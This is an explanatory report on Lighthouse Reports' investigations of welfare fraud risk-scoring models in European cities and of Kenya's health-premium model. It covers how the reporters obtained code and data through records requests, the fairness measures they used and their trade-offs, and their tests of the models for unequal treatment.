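# How Lighthouse Reports investigates welfare algorithms

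## Welfare risk scores and how their fairness is measured

Lighthouse Reports is a European non-profit newsroom that investigates jointly with other news organisations. In 2021, one of its teams began examining the statistical models that European welfare agencies use to pick people for fraud checks. The resulting series, Suspicion Machines, started in March 2023. Lighthouse has since applied the same methods to other agencies and, in 2026, to a Kenyan system that sets what households pay for public health insurance.

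The European models give each person a risk score, an estimate of how likely a check is to find fraud or a mistake, and the agency investigates the people who score high. In the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the Lighthouse team recalls that Accenture, a consulting firm that helped build Rotterdam's model, advertised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and that a Rotterdam alderman said there was no bias in the model's inputs or outputs. Outsiders with enough access could test such claims, and the series set out to do so. The team also doubted that the problem the models were meant to solve was as large as claimed. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), consulting firms put fraud near 5 percent of benefits spending, while some national audit offices estimate 0.2 to 0.4 percent.

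In five places, Lighthouse obtained enough code or data to run its own tests. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodologies Archive* (2026) lists the last three audits in the table below with their dates. The archive collects the technical notes on methodology that the newsroom publishes with its stories.

| Place | Agency | Purpose of the model | Published | Media partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | City of Rotterdam | Rank welfare recipients for fraud investigation | 2023 | WIRED, Vers Beton, Follow the Money, VPRO Argos |
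| France | CNAF, the family benefits agency | Score recipients of family and housing benefits for checks | 2023 | Le Monde |
| Sweden | Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency | Select people for benefit fraud investigation | 2024 | Svenska Dagbladet |
| Amsterdam | City of Amsterdam | Select new welfare applications for investigation | 2025 | MIT Technology Review, Trouw |
| Kenya | Social Health Authority | Predict household income to set health premiums | 2026 | Africa Uncensored, The Guardian |

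Lighthouse also reported on welfare systems in Spain, Denmark and Serbia, with less technical access to the models.

The systems differ in reach. Rotterdam's model scored the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. CNAF has scored everyone who receives its family and housing benefits since 2010, and 32 million people live in households that receive a CNAF benefit, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). Some of the models are no longer running. Rotterdam put its model on hold in mid-2021, before the audit appeared, and Amsterdam abandoned its model after a pilot in 2023. The Swedish agency suspended its model after the country's data protection authority stepped in, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

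### From past cases to an investigation

Risk-scoring models are built from labelled records of past cases, known as training data. Rotterdam used records of people it had already investigated and labelled each one fraud or no fraud. In its methodology note on the city, Lighthouse Reports notes that the fraud label covered unintentional as well as deliberate breaches of the rules, so a recipient who misread a form could get the same label as one who hid income. Each record also contained 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood, marital status and caseworkers' subjective assessments, some of them about physical appearance.

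A program then searches the training data for patterns that separate the two labels. Rotterdam's source code used a gradient boosting machine, which builds decision trees one after another. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a person (up to nine in Rotterdam's case), such as whether the person is female, and each path through the questions ends in a number. Each new tree is built to correct the mistakes of the one before it. Rotterdam's model combined the numbers from 500 trees and scaled the result to a score between 0 and 1. Anyone who has the finished model file can enter a person's variables, real or invented, and compute a score.

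The agency still has to decide which scores warrant further scrutiny. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam ranked all its recipients by score and referred the top 10 percent. It selected an average of about 1,000 people a year for investigation. Amsterdam set a fixed cutoff instead. Its model, Smart Check, scored new applications on 15 variables and sent those scoring above 0.56 for further scrutiny.

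A flag alone does not deny anyone a benefit. The *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes three human steps after the flag: one enforcement employee checks whether the application merits investigation, a second investigates it, and an employee of another department makes the decision. But the investigation itself is a burden. Officials in Amsterdam can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. In Rotterdam, investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to figures from a policy adviser to the city, reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the story that Lighthouse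 produced with MIT Technology Review and Trouw.

Kenya's model differs from this scheme at the last step, because its output sets a premium instead of flagging people. It predicts a household's income from 43 variables, such as whether the roof is made of tiles or iron sheets. When the prediction is wrong, the household is charged too much or too little.

The fraud models learn about wrongdoing only from labels assigned by earlier officials. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam that the city says it consulted, told the reporters that if caseworkers made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could wrongly learn that this group commits more fraud. Removing ethnicity from the variables does not solve the problem, because another variable, such as language skill, can act as a proxy for it.

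The selection of cases also skews the training data. Such data contain only people whom someone once decided to investigate, but the agency applies the model to everyone. In Amsterdam, more than half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers in their ordinary work flagged around 7 percent of beneficiaries. The city also conceded that the label was open to subjective interpretation. These problems affect audits as well, because an auditor usually has to rely on the same kind of labels to count a model's mistakes. If caseworkers wrongly marked many foreign applicants as worth investigating, a model that repeated their judgment would look accurate.

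### Studying the outputs or the whole system

The best-known earlier investigation of a risk score is *Machine Bias*, published in 2016 by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica. It examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges in the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of the white ones. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis. It also kept the specific calculations secret, so ProPublica could measure the disparity but could not examine the model to find the cause.

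Lighthouse wanted to examine what its team calls the full life cycle of an algorithm: the variables, the training data, the type of model and the resulting scores. Reporters need the model file, not just its outputs, to change one trait of one person and see the effect on the score.

Even with access to a model, reporters need outcome data to check how accurate its predictions were. ProPublica had this data for the defendants it studied. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports had the code, the model file and the training data, but no figures on the model's accuracy for different groups. It could establish that women scored higher than men, but could not compare this with how often investigators found fraud among women and among men. Amsterdam supplied both the model and summary counts of its correct and incorrect flags for each group.

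### Four ways to count unfairness

These counts fit into a table called a confusion matrix, which sorts applications by whether the model flagged them and whether officials judged them worth investigating. A true positive is an application that the model flagged and officials judged worth investigating. A false positive is one that was flagged but not worth investigating. A false negative is one that was worth investigating but not flagged, and a true negative is one that was neither flagged nor worth investigating.

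In its Amsterdam note, Lighthouse Reports gives percentages for the city's first version of Smart Check, separately for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship. Scaled to 10,000 people in each group, they imply these counts:

| Per 10,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| False positives (FP) | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| False negatives (FN) | 2,435 | 2,614 |
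| True negatives (TN) | 2,261 | 3,928 |

Lighthouse derives four fairness measures from the matrix. By each measure, a model is fair if the figure is the same for both groups.

| Measure | What it compares | Formula | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | (TP + FP) / total | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | Of the people not worth investigating, the share flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
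| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | FP / total | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people flagged, the share flagged wrongly | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures. They were more likely to be flagged, and among applicants with nothing wrong in their files, the model flagged 44 percent of those who were non-Dutch and 26 percent of those who were Dutch. The false discovery rate, however, was higher for Dutch applicants. 40 percent of their flags were wrong, compared with 33 percent for non-Dutch applicants. This result is often reported as precision, which is one minus the false discovery rate, and was about 60 percent for Dutch applicants and 67 percent for non-Dutch applicants.

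Statistical parity is the only one of the four measures that needs no outcome data, so Lighthouse relied on it heavily in Rotterdam. Lighthouse also used a stricter version there, controlled statistical parity, which tests whether the model treats two people differently when they differ in only one trait. If women score higher than men only because the women in the data are younger, the model violates simple statistical parity but passes the controlled version.

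Lighthouse attributes the Amsterdam percentages above to the original model but does not say which set of cases they come from. The city gave Lighthouse matrices for three sets: the training and test data, a "pre-pilot" set of applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and the live pilot of 2023. The false positive share is 1.29 times as high for non-Dutch as for Dutch applicants, which fits the 30 percent difference that Lighthouse reports for the pre-pilot. But the counts imply that officials had labelled about 60 percent of the non-Dutch and 47 percent of the Dutch cases as worth investigating, and proportions that high look more like the training data. The figures are useful for showing how the measures behave, but they are a poor guide to how many people who apply for welfare in Amsterdam have done something wrong.

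### Why the measures disagree

The measures give different results partly because they have different denominators. Three of them start from the number of people wrongly flagged, which was 1,768 non-Dutch and 1,370 Dutch applicants. The false positive share divides this number by everyone in the group. The false positive rate divides it by the people who did not merit investigation. There were fewer of these among non-Dutch applicants (4,029 against 5,298), so the gap between the groups is wider. The false discovery rate divides it by everyone the model flagged. Because the model flagged many more non-Dutch applicants (5,304 against 3,458), the wrongly flagged make up a smaller fraction of them than of the flagged Dutch applicants.

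Underneath lies the difference between 60 and 47 percent. The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the relation that ties the measures together. It uses one more quantity, the false negative rate: of the people worth investigating, the share that the model missed. Writing p for the share of a group labelled worth investigating,

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

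The formula follows from counting true and false positives. Of the share p who merit investigation, the model flags the fraction 1 − false negative rate, the true positives. Precision is the fraction of flags that are correct, so there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives for each true positive. Dividing the false positives by the share who do not merit investigation, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

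For the non-Dutch applicants p is 0.597 and the false negative rate 0.408, so the formula gives 1.482 × 0.5 × 0.592 = 0.439. For the Dutch applicants p is 0.470 and the false negative rate 0.556, which gives 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259. Both results match the published false positive rates. Because the relation holds for any confusion matrix, the match confirms that the published percentages are consistent with one another.

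Even if the model had been 64 percent precise for both groups and had caught 50 percent of the cases that merited investigation in each, with p unchanged, its false positive rate would have been 41.7 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 25.0 percent for Dutch applicants. That gap would come entirely from the difference in p, the share of each group's labelled cases that merited investigation. As long as p differs between the groups and the model makes mistakes, at least one of these measures must be unequal.

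The dispute over COMPAS had the same form. ProPublica pointed to unequal false positive rates, and Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at similar rates. Both were right about the numbers. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives a precision of 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, and Chouldechova found overall reoffending rates of 51 and 39 percent in the same county's data. Given that difference, nearly equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

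Chouldechova's relation rules out full equality on every measure at once, but it allows several gaps to narrow together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it says that any attempt to reduce bias on the false positive rate will invariably increase it on the false discovery rate, on statistical parity or on both. A perfectly accurate version of Smart Check would have had no false positives in either group, so three of the four gaps would have vanished. The fourth, the gap in the share of applicants flagged, would have narrowed from 18.5 points to 12.7, with 59.7 percent of non-Dutch and 47.0 percent of Dutch applicants flagged. The trade-off arises when a city tries to shift errors between groups without making fewer of them.

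The share p depends on the labels. If caseworkers had been too quick to mark non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, that would explain part of the difference between 60 and 47 percent, and the measured precision for non-Dutch applicants would be too high. None of the four measures can detect this, because the three that count errors treat the labels as correct and statistical parity ignores them.

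Somebody therefore has to choose a measure, based on which harm seems worst. The argument for the false discovery rate is that a flag should be equally likely to be wrong whichever group the applicant belongs to. Amsterdam considered this measure too narrowly focused on the efficiency of predictions and chose the false positive share instead, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15 percent of each group in these data, it would have met the city's standard. But among applicants whose applications were in order, 37 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 28 percent of Dutch applicants would still have been flagged.

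## Obtaining the code, the model and the data

Lighthouse gets most of its technical material through freedom-of-information requests, which are legal demands for records held by a public body. It reported more than a hundred requests in eight European countries in its guide for other journalists, published by the Pulitzer Center in 2023, but puts the number of countries at a dozen on the main page of the series. Only a handful of the requests led to code or data that the team could test.

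### Press questions first, then the request

The reporters usually start by asking the agency's press office whether the agency uses machine learning to predict fraud, what its systems are called and what general kinds of data they use. The answers help them judge whether a system is a simple algorithm or a machine-learning model, and how cooperative the agency will be. Gabriel Geiger, who leads the newsroom's work on algorithms, described the procedure again at a webinar in August 2025, recorded in mySociety's *How access to information can help us understand AI decision making*. By then the standard questions included whether a private vendor was involved.

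If the agency seems willing to help, the reporters can send their full template request, which covers eight items. The guide rates how hard each item is to get and suggests questions to ask about it.

| Item | Difficulty | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data or privacy impact assessment | Easy | Does the system use problematic kinds of data? Which risks does the agency admit, and has it reduced them? |
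| Caseworker handbook | Easy | How much do caseworkers know about the system? How do their decisions feed back into it? |
| Technical documentation | Medium | None listed (the example is Rotterdam's handbook for its data scientists) |
| Performance evaluations | Medium | How well does the system do its job, and do the criteria make sense? |
| Input variables | Medium | Does the model use legally protected traits, or obvious proxies for them? |
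| Source code | Hard | What did the developers choose on purpose? Did they fix the variables by hand or let the program select them? |
| Model file | Hard | Does the model judge everyone by the same criteria? Which groups score higher, and which does it misjudge more often? |
| Training data | Very hard | Do the past cases represent the people being scored? How did the agency sample them? |

The list has no row for outcome data, though reporters need it to find out for which groups a model is inaccurate. The labels in the training data may partly substitute for it.

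When an agency looks uncooperative, the reporters split the template into smaller requests. In their experience, such agencies cut off communication once they understand that someone wants to audit their system. A broad request also gives them a procedural reason to stall. Geiger now divides the material into three tiers. The first is papers that should accompany any large IT project, such as impact assessments, contracts and database documentation. The second is caseworker manuals, performance evaluations and the full set of variables with their weights. The third is the source code, the training data and the model file, which the team requests last. The early documents help the team word later requests precisely, and they may support a first story if the agency refuses everything else.

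Requests for information have to fit each country's law. Geiger recalled losing a lot of time by sending the same template everywhere. In Britain, reporters can ask an open question, such as what a piece of software is called, but in the Netherlands they have to ask for a specific document. Dutch agencies also commonly take six months to reply, so three rounds of requests could last a year and a half. The usual limit in Britain is about a month, with extensions.

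How hard each item is to obtain also varies between countries. At the same webinar, Morgan Currie of the University of Edinburgh presented a study, written with Alli Spring, of 51 requests about automated fraud detection at the UK Department for Work and Pensions. The department granted seven requests in full and 24 in part, refused 16, and said it did not have the information for the other four. Lighthouse's list rates data protection impact assessments as "easy" to get, but with one exception the department released them only after the requester had complained to the Information Commissioner, the British regulator. Others who asked for the same documents but did not complain did not receive them.

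### The gaming argument

European freedom-of-information laws let a public body withhold records if their release would hinder its checks for crimes or administrative offences. Welfare agencies cite this exemption, arguing that fraudsters who knew how the model worked could change whatever raised their scores and escape investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center guide, Lighthouse encountered this argument in every country where it had filed requests by 2023. Currie found that the British department also mostly cited the risk to law enforcement.

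Lighthouse replied that most of the variables in Rotterdam's model describe traits people cannot change or can barely change. Age had the most influence on the score, and changing one's legal age is nearly impossible. The team called the argument that people could game the system "completely baseless" for the algorithms it had investigated.

Disclosing how a risk model works can make it easier to game. People cannot change their age, but someone who learns that their age group scores low also learns that a check is unlikely. Other variables are easy to change, such as the number of times a person had emailed the city, which was on Rotterdam's list. In France, the model that CNAF used from 2014 to 2020 had 33 variables, and somewhat fewer than half of them concerned changes of address and dealings with the agency. One was the number of months since the person's last email to CNAF. Lighthouse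 Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* reports that an email within the past two months lowered the score, a gap of three to four months raised it, and a gap of five months lowered it again.

Lighthouse gives the example of a person with a risk score of 0.52, whom a three-to-four-month gap between emails could push over 0.6, the approximate cutoff Lighthouse used. The French model calculates the risk score by adding up the weights of a person's variables to get a raw score, x, and applying the formula 1 / (1 + e^−x). Risk scores of 0.52 and 0.6 correspond to raw scores of 0.08 and 0.41, so the gap must add at least 0.33 to the raw score. A fraudster who knew this could avoid the increase by emailing the agency every month.

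The gaming argument therefore has some force when an agency still uses a model with variables like this one. But the agency could black out those variables and release the rest. It could also ask whether a variable that a single email can change is a good sign of fraud. The argument is weaker for a retired model, unless its successor uses the same variables. Rotterdam was still resisting the release of its model file a year after it stopped using the model.

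### Rotterdam's appeal and side negotiations

Rotterdam was the most open agency from the start. According to *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier Lighthouse Reports investigation with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, the city voluntarily released some of its code and technical information. Lighthouse Reports says its first request produced the source code, the variables and their relative importance, evaluations of the model's performance and the data scientists' handbook. The reporters searched the code and noticed that the model file was missing, so they could not compute anyone's score.

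The dispute over that file lasted about a year. Lighthouse appealed formally while negotiating with city officials. At one point the city agreed to create synthetic data, which the team could have used to train a similar model. At another it agreed to let the reporters into what they call its "basement", where they could run tests on the real training data on an offline computer and take away aggregate results. Each time a deal seemed close, the city backed out. During the long silences the reporters filed new requests, which gradually brought in a few more documents and made clear that they would not give up.

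An independent committee heard the appeal in September 2022. Dutch public records law offered it little guidance, and the chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model file as a PDF. Days later, before the committee had ruled, the city invited Lighthouse to a meeting and agreed to hand over the file.

It is hard to say why the city gave in. In the guide, the team says it strongly believes it would never have obtained the file without the side negotiations. On its main page, Lighthouse instead stresses that the city faced possible court action. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, cited openness and a wish to learn from others. These explanations are compatible, and one case cannot show which pressure was decisive.

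Rotterdam never agreed to release the training data, citing privacy. It sent an HTML file with a histogram of each variable. When the reporters inspected the code behind the charts, they found the records of individual people. The city later confirmed the mistake, said that "this should not have happened" and reported the disclosure to its privacy officer.

The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but hundreds of details about one person can still identify them. Lighthouse moved the files to a secure location and restricted access. After consulting privacy experts and media freedom lawyers, it decided to keep the data for the analysis and delete it after publication. It relied on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law and on the public interest in a system that had selected thousands of people for investigation. The team says it could have run its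 experiment without the training data, though less robustly, which weakens the case for keeping the data.

American reporters rarely get this far. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, an April 2023 column by Todd Feathers for the newsroom The Markup, contrasts Rotterdam with the experience of journalists and campaigners in the United States. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, had asked many agencies about Fraudcaster, a commercial fraud-detection program. Many never answered, which is illegal. Some released contracts that promised validation tests but resisted releasing the results, calling them proprietary or confidential. The organisation had not asked for the program's code or training data, and Feathers usually does not ask for them either. In Michigan, a lawyer for people wrongly accused by the state's unemployment system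 was still unsure, ten years after the system's launch, whether he had seen the actual algorithm. The column shows that buying software from a company gives an agency a second ground for refusal, trade secrecy, but Feathers did not survey agencies systematically, so it does not establish how often they refuse.

Sometimes the agency does not have the information. At the mySociety webinar, Jake Hurfurt of the British campaign group Big Brother Watch said that the company Xantura sold risk-scoring software to local councils but would not give them the full list of variables. Hurfurt asked a few dozen councils for documents, received slightly different ones from each, and pieced together a fairly detailed picture.

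### Older versions in France

Lighthouse and Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch first asked for the French code in 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* recounts that CNAF sent the source code but blacked out the variables, so nobody could tell what raised or lowered a score. An appeal failed, and the team turned to other countries.

Meanwhile two French groups, La Quadrature du Net and Changer de Cap, were campaigning for the code's release. According to La Quadrature du Net's court filing, *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2024), the group requested the code in 2022, CNAF refused, and the group took the matter to CADA, the French commission on access to administrative documents. In December 2022 CADA found that CNAF could release earlier versions in full. Three months later CNAF handed over partial code for the 2010 and 2014 models.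 It held back some variables of the 2014 model because they might "still be present in the model in force", and refused to release the current model.

In June 2023 Le Monde asked for the code and documentation, and CNAF sent both older models with every variable named. If both accounts are right, the newspaper received variables that the agency had withheld from campaigners a few months earlier as too sensitive. Le Monde also got the current model's code, with most variables renamed "variable_1", "variable_2" and so on, though ten names remained visible, perhaps by accident.

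The French source code contains the weights of all the model's variables, so anyone with the unredacted version can compute a score without a separate model file. But Lighthouse and Le Monde had to concentrate on the 2014 model, which CNAF had stopped using in 2020.

After the refusal, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations argued in a filing to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, that the older code and CNAF's public statements pointed to discrimination in the current model. They said the court should treat this as established unless the agency produced the current model's code. CNAF published the code of a new model in January 2026 but was still defending the secrecy of the disputed version in court five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026).

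### A second holder of the data in Sweden

In October 2021 Lighthouse sent its first request to Försäkringskassan, which refused it. Over the next three years the reporters sent dozens more and exchanged hundreds of emails with the agency. They also went to court twice, as they report in *Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. The agency rejected nearly every request. It would not even say how many people its models had flagged, or whether it had trained the models on random samples, arguing that people could use the information to game the system.

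Such facts are of little use to a fraudster. Someone who knows how many people are flagged can roughly estimate the chance of a check, but not work out how to avoid one. Lighthouse also asked for the results of fairness tests on traits that people cannot control. The agency refused, and declined to explain how those results would help anyone evade investigation.

The reporters then tested how far the secrecy went by requesting figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports. The agency told them that the figures were confidential, which is good evidence that it was not weighing each request on its merits. A senior official also wrote "let's hope we are done with him!" about one of the reporters in an email on which that reporter was copied.

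The ISF, the independent body that supervises Försäkringskassan, concluded in a 2018 report that one of the agency's models did not treat people equally. Lighthouse asked the ISF for the data behind the report. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains that the ISF released it, although Försäkringskassan had refused to release the same dataset.

The dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 over a benefit for parents who stay home with sick children. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. For each person, the dataset records whether investigators found a mistake. Lighthouse lacked this outcome data in Rotterdam. But the ISF supplied the dataset in five versions that could not be linked, each with a single characteristic such as gender or income, so the reporters could examine women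 and people with a foreign background, but not women with a foreign background. Without the code or the variables, they also could not find out what caused a difference between groups.

### Remote tests in Amsterdam

Lighthouse asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data in early 2023 (Lighthouse's methodology note gives both January and spring). The city promptly released its code, models and extensive documentation and invited the reporters to an online meeting. Officials had worked hard to make Smart Check fair and were confident that they had succeeded.

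Data protection law barred the city from sharing records of how the model had scored real applicants, so Lighthouse and the city agreed on remote testing. Lighthouse wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back only the totals for each group. Lighthouse says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, this arrangement was a first.

Remote testing protects applicants' privacy, but the reporters have to trust the agency they are auditing. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that the city could have sent wrong or even invented numbers. The team saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports. It was more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. Officials failed to recreate the original split of cases into training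 and test data. Some figures also differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings held.

Under the arrangement that Rotterdam offered and then withdrew, the reporters would have run the tests themselves, which would have removed part of this problem. They would still have had to rely on the city's assurance that the machine held the right data.

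### A partial answer in Kenya

In August 2025 Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse's Kenyan partner, asked the Social Health Authority for the formula, variables and weights of the model that sets health premiums. The authority did not acknowledge the request, so the reporters complained to Kenya's Ombudsman, the Commission on Administrative Justice, which ordered the authority to respond. allAfrica's *Ombudsman Orders Release of NHIF, SHA Hospital Payment Records Within 21 Days* reports that the commission has also used the Access to Information Act of 2016 to order the release of hospital payment records.

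The reply came in November 2025. According to Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya*, it included the formula, the 43 variables and the name of the training data, a 2021 survey of 17,000 households. It left out the coefficients, the weights the model gives each variable. From these, a household could see which answers on the form lower its premium, so the gaming argument would have been stronger in Kenya than in Rotterdam.

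But Lighthouse could recover the coefficients because the model is a linear regression, a method that finds the weights that best fit a set of data. Anyone with the same data, variables and formula can calculate the same weights. Kenya's statistics bureau offered most of the survey in an online catalogue and gave the reporters the missing variables, such as which assets a household owned. Lighthouse then rebuilt the model, using 80 percent of the households to calculate the weights and the rest to test it.

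The reconstruction relies on the authority's reply, so if officials cleaned the data differently or adjusted the predictions afterwards, the real premiums would differ from the rebuilt model's. Lighthouse also obtained a report from IDinsight, a consultancy that evaluated the model for the authority shortly before its launch in 2024. IDinsight recommended a different design, in which a first model sorts households into broad income tiers and further models then place them in narrower bands. A year later the authority described only the simpler regression. Lighthouse built and tested both versions. This was a sensible precaution, because the authority's description is the main evidence of which model is in use.

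The table sets out what the reporters had in each case by the time they published.

| Place | Obtained | Withheld or unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Source code, model file, variables, performance evaluations, handbook; training data by accident | Accuracy figures for different groups; the city had also refused the training data |
| France | Full code of the 2010 and 2014 models; redacted code of the current model; overall results of its investigations | Most variable names in the current model; outcome data for different groups |
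| Sweden | Outcome data on 6,129 people investigated in 2017, from the ISF | Source code, variables, recent fairness evaluations, number of people flagged |
| Amsterdam | Source code, models, documentation; totals from tests that the city ran | Records of individual applicants |
| Kenya | Formula and 43 variables; survey data from the statistics bureau; IDinsight's report | Coefficients |

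## Testing the models for unequal treatment

Lighthouse could test how a person's details affected the model's output, how often the flags were wrong, or both, depending on the material it had obtained in each place.

### Changing one trait at a time in Rotterdam

Lighthouse Reports tested all 315 variables in Rotterdam's model in two ways. The simple test compared groups of real people in the training data, for example by the share of women and of men whose scores fell in the top 10 percent. In the second test, called controlled statistical parity, the team made two copies of the dataset, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Each person then had two scores, and only gender could explain any difference between them.

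| Comparison | Real groups | Trait changed for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of women compared with men | 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Parents among high scorers, relative to their share of the data | Almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times (one child) |
| Chance of a flag without a pass in the Dutch language requirement, compared with a pass | Almost 2 times | More than 1.5 times |

The two tests can give very different results. Real parents were heavily over-represented among high scorers, mostly because of variables that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship, rather than parenthood itself. By contrast, the penalty for being a woman grew once everything else was equal. Overall, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the cutoff. Language had the largest of these effects. When the team changed the variables for Dutch proficiency together, people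 with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely as proficient speakers to exceed the cutoff.

Some variables have to change together. A parent must have at least one child, and a person who lives in one district cannot live in the other eight. The team found more than 130 such rules in the source code and the data and adjusted the linked variables to match. Copying can still produce unlikely profiles, such as someone over 60 with a young child, and a model's scores are unreliable for people unlike those in its training data.

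A model may also behave differently on the data it was trained on than on new data. The reporters therefore repeated the tests on synthetic records, generated by a program to imitate the patterns in the real ones. Most results held, but in the simple comparison men were now slightly more likely than women to get a high score. Changing only the gender in a record from male to female still clearly raised the score. The evidence that being a woman raised a person's score is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model flagged more women in practice.

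The synthetic records could not fill gaps in the data they imitated. Age influenced the score far more than any other variable, and younger people scored higher. Yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. It also contained too many people with a fraud label, around half, compared with 21 percent in a random sample of the city's recipients.

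The team also changed several traits at once, making everyone in one copy of the data a migrant mother and everyone in the other a single Dutch man. More than 26 percent of the migrant mothers exceeded the cutoff, over five times the share of the Dutch men. But the team had picked traits it already knew raised the score, so this ratio shows how the model behaves near its extremes, not how it treats two typical groups of recipients.

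The copying test shows how a trait affects a model's scores, but not whether its predictions are wrong. If mothers in financial trouble did make more reporting mistakes, an accurate model would score them higher, and the test would find a gap. The records that Rotterdam leaked had no fraud labels, so Lighthouse could not tell whether a gap was justified. The test can also miss bias, because a model without a gender variable would pass the test for gender even if other variables led it to flag far more women.

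The city's evaluation found the model 50 percent better than random selection at finding breaches. If random checks find a breach in 21 percent of cases, checks on the cases the model flags would find one in about 32 percent, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is too harsh if the city's figure is right.

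Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and all these results concern the version used in 2020 and 2021. *The Mathematical Validation of AI* (Versluis, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reused Lighthouse's synthetic data and profiles, found that small changes to the inputs or their weights could substantially alter the bias against particular profiles.

### Coefficients and profiles in France

The French model's code shows the effect of each variable directly, so a copying test is unnecessary. The model is a logistic regression with a fixed coefficient, or weight, for each answer. According to Lighthouse Reports, the 33 variables can take more than 100 values, with coefficients between −0.81 and 0.89. A household's coefficients add up to its raw score.

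A given coefficient changes the risk score most for people in the middle of the scale. Adding 0.5 to a raw score of 0 raises the risk score from 0.50 to 0.62, but adding it to a raw score of −2 raises the risk score only from 0.12 to 0.18. Lighthouse and Le Monde therefore used raw scores to compare traits, and risk scores to show how close someone was to being investigated.

To build a profile, the reporters fixed the variables that defined it and varied all the others to find the lowest and highest possible raw scores. They then averaged the risk score over that range. The cutoff was about 0.6. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, and a person who worked and received disability benefits averaged 0.66.

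The method gives every raw score in the range equal weight, even if hardly anyone has a score near either end, so these are not averages of real people. Applied to the model's full range, from −12.89 to 9.83, it gives an average of 0.43, whatever scores French households actually have. The profiles also don't account for some traits that tend to go together. Having a child aged 12 to 18 raises the score, for example, but parents of teenagers are often over 34, which lowers it.

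The 0.6 cutoff is also approximate. CNAF's regional offices carry out the investigations, so the effective cutoff probably varied by region. Lighthouse chose 0.6 because 89 percent of the people the model flagged had at least that score. But many people who scored above 0.6 may never have been investigated, because the model selected only about one household in 200 each year, which made up nearly seven in ten of the roughly 100,000 annual investigations.

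CNAF did release overall results for its newer model. Of the households the model flagged, 35 percent had to repay money, while random checks in 2016 and 2017 found a debt in about 15 percent of cases. The years differ, but the gap suggests that the model was much better than chance at finding debts. CNAF had also trained its models on randomly selected households, which should have avoided Rotterdam's sampling problem. But CNAF did not break the results down by group, so the reporters could not tell whether disabled workers' higher scores matched a higher rate of mistakes.

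### Comparing flags with mistakes in Sweden

In Sweden, the reporters could make that comparison but could not see the model. The agency had picked 1,047 parents at random, and their cases show how often each group makes mistakes when no model has selected them.

Lighthouse Reports used the random sample to estimate figures for all 977,730 applicants. Men made up 43.94 percent of the sample, for example, so the team assumed about 430,000 applicants were men. It applied each group's rate of mistakes in the same way and combined the results with data on the 5,082 people the model had selected.

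| Groups compared | Chance of selection | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | More than 1.5 | More than 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | More than 3.3 | More than 3 | 1.19 |
| Below / above median income | 2.97 | More than 3 | 1.09 |

The ratios compare small probabilities. If the model scored every applicant, it selected roughly 6 in 1,000 women and 4 in 1,000 men.

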